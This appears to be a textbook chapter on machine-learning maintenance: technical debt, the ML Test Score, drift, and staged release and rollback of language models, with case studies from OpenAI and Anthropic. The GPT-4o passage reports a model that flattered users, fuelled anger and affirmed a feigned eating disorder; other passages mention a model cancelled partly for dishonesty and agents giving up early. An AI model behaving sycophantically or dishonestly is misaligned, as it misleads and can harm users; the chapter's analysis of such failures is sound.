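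Old inputs can also cause failures. In one of the paper's examples, a company replaces its product numbers but leaves both the old and new ones in the data. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, a programmer deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions fail although nobody has changed the model.

Machine learning systems can also influence their own training data. If investigators look only at claims that a fraud model marks as suspicious, they never find the fraud it misses, and the next version is trained to treat those claims as honest. Sending investigators a small random sample of the other claims would help, though they would waste some visits on honest claims.

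Sculley and colleagues described experience at Google and did not measure how common or expensive each problem was. Several of the problems also apply to language models. A filter tuned to one model's outputs may block good answers from the next. Entanglement is worse, because a language model has no short list of named features to examine. But the firm that builds the product often doesn't train the model, so part of the technical debt now belongs to the model's developer, and the firm may discover it only when the developer changes something.

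### The ML Test Score

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, also at Google, turned this kind of experience into a checklist. *The ML Test Score* lists 28 tests in four groups of seven.

| Group | Examples of what a team should test |
| --- | --- |
| Features and data | Whether the inputs match written expectations; whether private data is protected |
| Model development | Whether the model works for important groups of users; how much harm an outdated model does |
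| Infrastructure | Whether training gives reproducible results; whether the team can quickly restore an earlier model |
| Monitoring | Whether the live inputs resemble the training data; whether predictions are getting worse |

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four groups' totals, with a maximum of 7. A score of 0 means the system is more of a research project than a product, and anything above 5 counts as exceptional.

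Suppose the team behind the insurer's fraud model gets 5 points for data, 4 for model development, 3.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its average of 3.25 would fall in the paper's range for critical systems, but its score is the lowest of the four, 0.5, which indicates possible serious gaps in reliability. To raise its score, the team would have to monitor the live model rather than add more data tests. This rule prevents a team from making up for a weak area with points from areas that are easier to test, much as a separate minimum for honesty can stop a release that an average would allow.

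Breck and colleagues tried the checklist on 36 systems at Google and found it useful even for experienced teams. One team discovered that it had no tests for a thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs. But the score only measures whether teams carry out the tests, not how well the product performs. It also gives all 28 tests equal weight, although an insurer might reasonably care more about privacy than training speed.

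Most of the checklist's infrastructure and monitoring tests still make sense for a product built on a language model, especially the test of whether an earlier version can be restored. The tests of individual features don't apply because free text has no fixed columns, and a firm that rents its model can't test whether training is reproducible. The checklist also has few tests for an agent that takes twenty steps and changes records along the way.

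### Why a model decays when nobody changes it

A trained model reflects the data it learned from. If the world moves on, the model can become less accurate although its code and weights stay exactly the same. Engineers call this *drift*, and it has two main forms. Write *x* for the input, such as a claim, and *y* for the right answer. How often each combination occurs is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

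The mix of inputs, *P*(*x*), may change. Suppose a model reads 95% of typed claims correctly and 70% of photographed ones. When 90% of claims are typed, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%. If customers start using their phones and half the claims arrive as photographs, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind has not changed.

The right answer for the same input, *P*(*y* | *x*), may also change. If the insurer extends its policies to cover floods in January, the model should start approving flood claims that it would have been right to refuse in December. The incoming claims may look the same as before, so monitoring only the inputs would not detect the change. The insurer would need to compare the model's answers with new decisions by its handlers.

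Google Flu Trends estimated US flu cases from what people typed into Google's search engine. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They thought one likely cause was Google's own changes to the search engine, such as suggesting further searches, which altered what people typed. Media coverage of flu may also have led healthy people to search for it. Google had updated the model before, but regular maintenance did not prevent these errors, even though official figures that would have revealed them were available within weeks.

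Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy, but it can bring back the problems of entangled features and feedback loops. A retrained model also needs testing like any other new version. With a language model, a firm can sometimes avoid retraining by supplying current documents with each question. When the insurer changes its flood cover, its supplier can replace the policy text the same day, much as Digital updated a component description.

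The change is harder to notice than it was with numerical features. A team can easily plot the average claim size each month, but two months of customer letters may differ in thousands of ways, most of them harmless. The firm could track simple measures, such as the share of claims with photographs or the share that the assistant passes to a person. It still needs experienced handlers to check a new random sample of claims every month for mistakes that don't affect those measures.

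## Staged release, monitoring and rollback of language models

Developers can replace a language model that is already in use overnight. They try to limit the damage from faulty versions by giving each new version to a few people first, watching for problems and keeping the old version ready to restore. OpenAI and Anthropic both work roughly this way, but both have released faulty versions.

### From staff to everyone

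OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT's model at the time. It first ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and safety. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to judge whether it behaved sensibly. If the results were good, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of users who still had the old one.

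Anthropic also runs benchmarks and spot checks, then releases a new version to a small "canary" group of users. If that group has no trouble, Anthropic releases it to more users.

| Stage | What the developer can measure | What it can easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Scores on stored tasks | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Use by staff | Whether the model seems helpful and sensible | Faults in settings that staff don't use |
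| Small share of live traffic | Error messages, crashes, response times | Wrong answers that look normal |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences, how much people use the product | Harm that users enjoy or notice only later |
| Wider access | Complaints, changes in use | Faults that produce scattered, contradictory reports |
| Rollback | Whether the old version works again | Harm already done |

Small faults are hard to detect even with live users. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of good answers and 20% of faulty ones. If a new version spoils 0.8% of its answers, the share of thumbs-downs rises only from 2% to 2.14%. The number of answers needed from each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

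*n* = 7.8 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of thumbs-downs. Here *n* is about 150,000. If the fault spoiled 16% of answers, about 600 would be enough. A frontier developer can collect 150,000 answers quickly, but the insurer's assistant, at 300 claims a day, would need well over a year for each version.

Some releases start with selected customers instead of a random share of users. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and OpenAI planned to extend access to subscribers on its most expensive plan, then to other subscribers and outside developers. This approach gives the company time to add computing power and initially keeps a model with dangerous abilities away from the general public. But the selected organisations are unlikely to include criminals or lonely teenagers, so the company learns little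 from them about how such people will use the model.

Customers also dislike waiting. According to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*, Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", and OpenAI compensated paying users for each day they went without the new model. Compensating users for delays gives a company a financial reason to shorten the early stages of a release.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. Besides flattering users, it agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

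The problem came from post-training, in which OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer gets the higher total, 7.5 to 5.4. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer does, 6.6 to 6.0, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

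Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined version also did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not identify flattery as the problem. Managers chose the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

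A larger A/B test would not have helped, because users tend to like flattery. It would only have measured their approval more precisely.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored use and feedback |
| Late Sunday | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
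| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI reacted quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the release to 1% of them over the weekend would have exposed about five million people instead. It might also have delayed the discovery of the sycophancy, since the A/B test had already shown that a small group could use the model without raising an alarm.

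### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as dishonesty, unreliability and false statements as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to try some versions on volunteers first, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of the model's dishonesty, suggests that behaviour can now block a release. OpenAI has also improved its announcements. In August 2026 it published a separate safety document, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for a partial update.

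On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, its model for users who pay little or nothing, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
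| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of an answer in the health test, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| Health questions, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Harder health questions | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| Mental health situations | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The last drop is about three points, and the new score has a standard error of about one point. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the drop is probably real.

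OpenAI kept its promise to publish known limitations, though it showed the factual error rates only in a graph. It had promised only to consider false statements as a reason to block a release, not to block every version that made more of them. The new version still made fewer than the August model, but the company evidently accepted some loss of accuracy for a change in style. It published no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

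### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Claude gave worse answers in August and September 2025, although Anthropic had not changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to faults in the software and servers that run Claude.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Around 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

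Errors in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, someone who sends 45 independent requests has about a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). Requests to Anthropic were not independent, since a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so the errors were concentrated among some customers.

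On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious mistakes.

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks its next word. The model calculates a probability for every possible *token*, a word or piece of a word, and picks one at random from the most likely. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which occasionally gave completely wrong results on some chips. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

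Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the tests were too imprecise. If 0.8% of the questions in a 500-question test went to the wrong server, and Claude failed all four of them, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the 1.8-point standard error of an 80% score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and users reported different symptoms on different services, so their reports did not point to a single cause.

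Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling it out to Amazon's and Google's cloud services two weeks later. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline in quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again attributes the problem to three overlapping changes, this time in the programming product instead of the servers.

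- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for an hour by deleting old reasoning once. A fault deleted it again at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
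- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

The change in default reasoning was a misjudged trade-off, since Anthropic's tests had detected its downside. The company's checks missed the other two problems. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use did not reveal the deletion fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also kept engineers from seeing it when they tried to reproduce it. The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

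Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, had meanwhile measured the decline by analysing more than 6,800 of AMD's Claude Code sessions. An automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early recorded no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* (2026). Anthropic disputed part of Laurenzo's explanation, and the analysis covers only one company's work. Still, InfoQ (2026) found that the reported symptoms largely matched the later postmortem, which suggests that a customer with good records can notice a decline that the developer's own tests miss.

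Anthropic seems to have kept its 2025 promises about the servers, as it says it could immediately confirm that the servers were not the cause this time. But it did not meet the wider aim of noticing a drop in quality before customers do, and it again found early complaints hard to tell apart from the usual ones. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the problem, and Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

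Anthropic promised that more employees would use the same version as the public and that it would run broad tests after every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Changes that might make Claude less capable would get a gradual rollout and a *soak period*, when a version runs under observation before more people receive it. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has kept these promises. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* shows nearly one new version a day between April and September 2026, which leaves little room for long soak periods, though most of these versions may not have needed one.

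### Outages and quieter faults

Developers usually fix outages much faster than declines in quality.

| Problem | Time from introduction or first notice to fix |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty code at OpenAI, July 2025 | About 20 minutes for one model, 35 for ChatGPT search |
| Errors in several Claude models, November 2026 | 18 minutes |
| Word limits in Claude Code | 4 days |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | About 5 days |
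| Corrupted words in Claude | 8 days |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 15 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days, and longer on other companies' clouds |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because companies write long postmortems mainly about faults that took a long time to find. But we should expect some contrast, since monitoring systems detect error messages far more easily than wrong answers.

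Rollback can also go wrong. In one incident, OpenAI restored service by undoing a configuration change, but a separate bug in its deployment system then interfered, and users had a second disruption.

Public figures on outages are too incomplete to allow comparisons between suppliers. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of trouble, including the time Claude took to recover after the fix. The incident would exceed a monthly error budget of 43 minutes if more than 55% of requests failed throughout, but Anthropic's status page reported "elevated errors", which could mean far fewer failures.

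In early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and apparently Gemini had problems on the same day. At the peak, the website Downdetector had complaints from nearly 38,000 Americans about ChatGPT, roughly 1,400 each about Claude and Grok, and 435 about Gemini, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. These numbers depend heavily on how many people use each product. Google's status page showed no problem with Gemini, according to Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*. The day showed clients that a second supplier may not be available when the first one fails.

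### What clients face when the model changes

The software firm in the insurance example wrote its instructions by trial and error for one model. A new model may follow the same instructions more literally, write longer answers or use a database differently. Pan and colleagues found that instructions, surrounding code and even tests become fitted to a particular model's behaviour, so a better model can break a working product. One team they interviewed had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

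Even developers need time to adapt their own products to a new model. Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.7, and still added the harmful word limits. Clients who get the model on launch day start later and know less about it than Anthropic does.

Retesting should compare the two versions claim by claim. If the old model gets 276 of 300 test claims right and the new one gets 279, accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, but the new model may have corrected 18 claims and made errors on 15 that the old one got right. By chance alone, those two numbers would typically differ by about √33, or nearly 6, so the gain of three is no evidence of improvement. The 15 new errors are more informative. If most of them are on photographs of handwritten forms, the firm can keep the old model for photographs while it works on the instructions, but it will have to maintain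 and test two sets of instructions.

Different versions of a model can share the same name. After the August 2026 update, ChatGPT's chat window used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's programming and office tools kept the July version under the same name. An engineer who tried a prompt in the chat window was therefore testing a different version from the one the tools would use.

Developers eventually retire old versions of their models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT and the related tools on 23 December 2026, less than six months after its wide release in July, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). The company generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. Some users objected that no replacement was as good for writing or security research. Developers who build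 their own products on a model may get a different timetable, but a contract for an AI product should still name the exact version and require notice before it changes. If the insurance assistant took twelve weeks to build on a model that lasted six months, the firm would need to start testing the replacement soon after launch.

Clients can also stage their own releases. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes had less serious consequences there and someone was available to check its work. The insurer could similarly show the new version's proposals only to handlers for a week.

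### Learning from release

The best argument for early release is that real use reveals faults nobody thought to test for. OpenAI makes this point about subtle changes in tone, and Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the faults in 2025 and 2026. Frequent small updates should also make a fault easier to trace, because each has fewer changes to examine. That advantage disappears if a developer combines several changes, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or lets them overlap, as Anthropic did twice.

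A small first stage limits how many people a fault can harm, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week, and one victim in ten complains. If 1% of 500 million users have the new version, the fault harms about five people a week. After two weeks the developer has received about one complaint, which it could easily overlook. If the developer then releases the version to everyone, the fault will harm about 500 people a week. The same stage works very well for common faults, because one that annoys one user in a hundred would affect 50,000 of the five million in the first week.

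Another objection is that users may not have consented to the test. OpenAI did not actively announce the flattering update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users did not know they were trying something new. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Someone who was really ill could have received the same answer. Testing on informed volunteers, as OpenAI has promised to do in some cases, deals with much of this problem, but it does not protect people who never use the product themselves, such as a claimant whose insurer is trying a new assistant.

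Some harm also remains after a rollback. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct deployed systems too quickly for full retraining. OpenAI therefore first changed the model's instructions, which reduced the flattery but did not remove its cause.

Early release is a good way to find faults that are common and easy to notice and reverse, such as Thai characters in an English answer or a setting that users dislike. For harm that users may welcome at first, the developer needs a specific test before release and people who watch for the problem afterwards, because user ratings can be misleading. Developers cannot rely on real use to reveal a fault that could cause rare but very serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon, because they would find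 it only after the harm had happened.

The case for early release is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a rollback is then impossible. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for a few months and learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. This would reveal ordinary faults, but not what people could do with the model after retraining it, so the developer would have to retrain the model and test it before publishing the weights.
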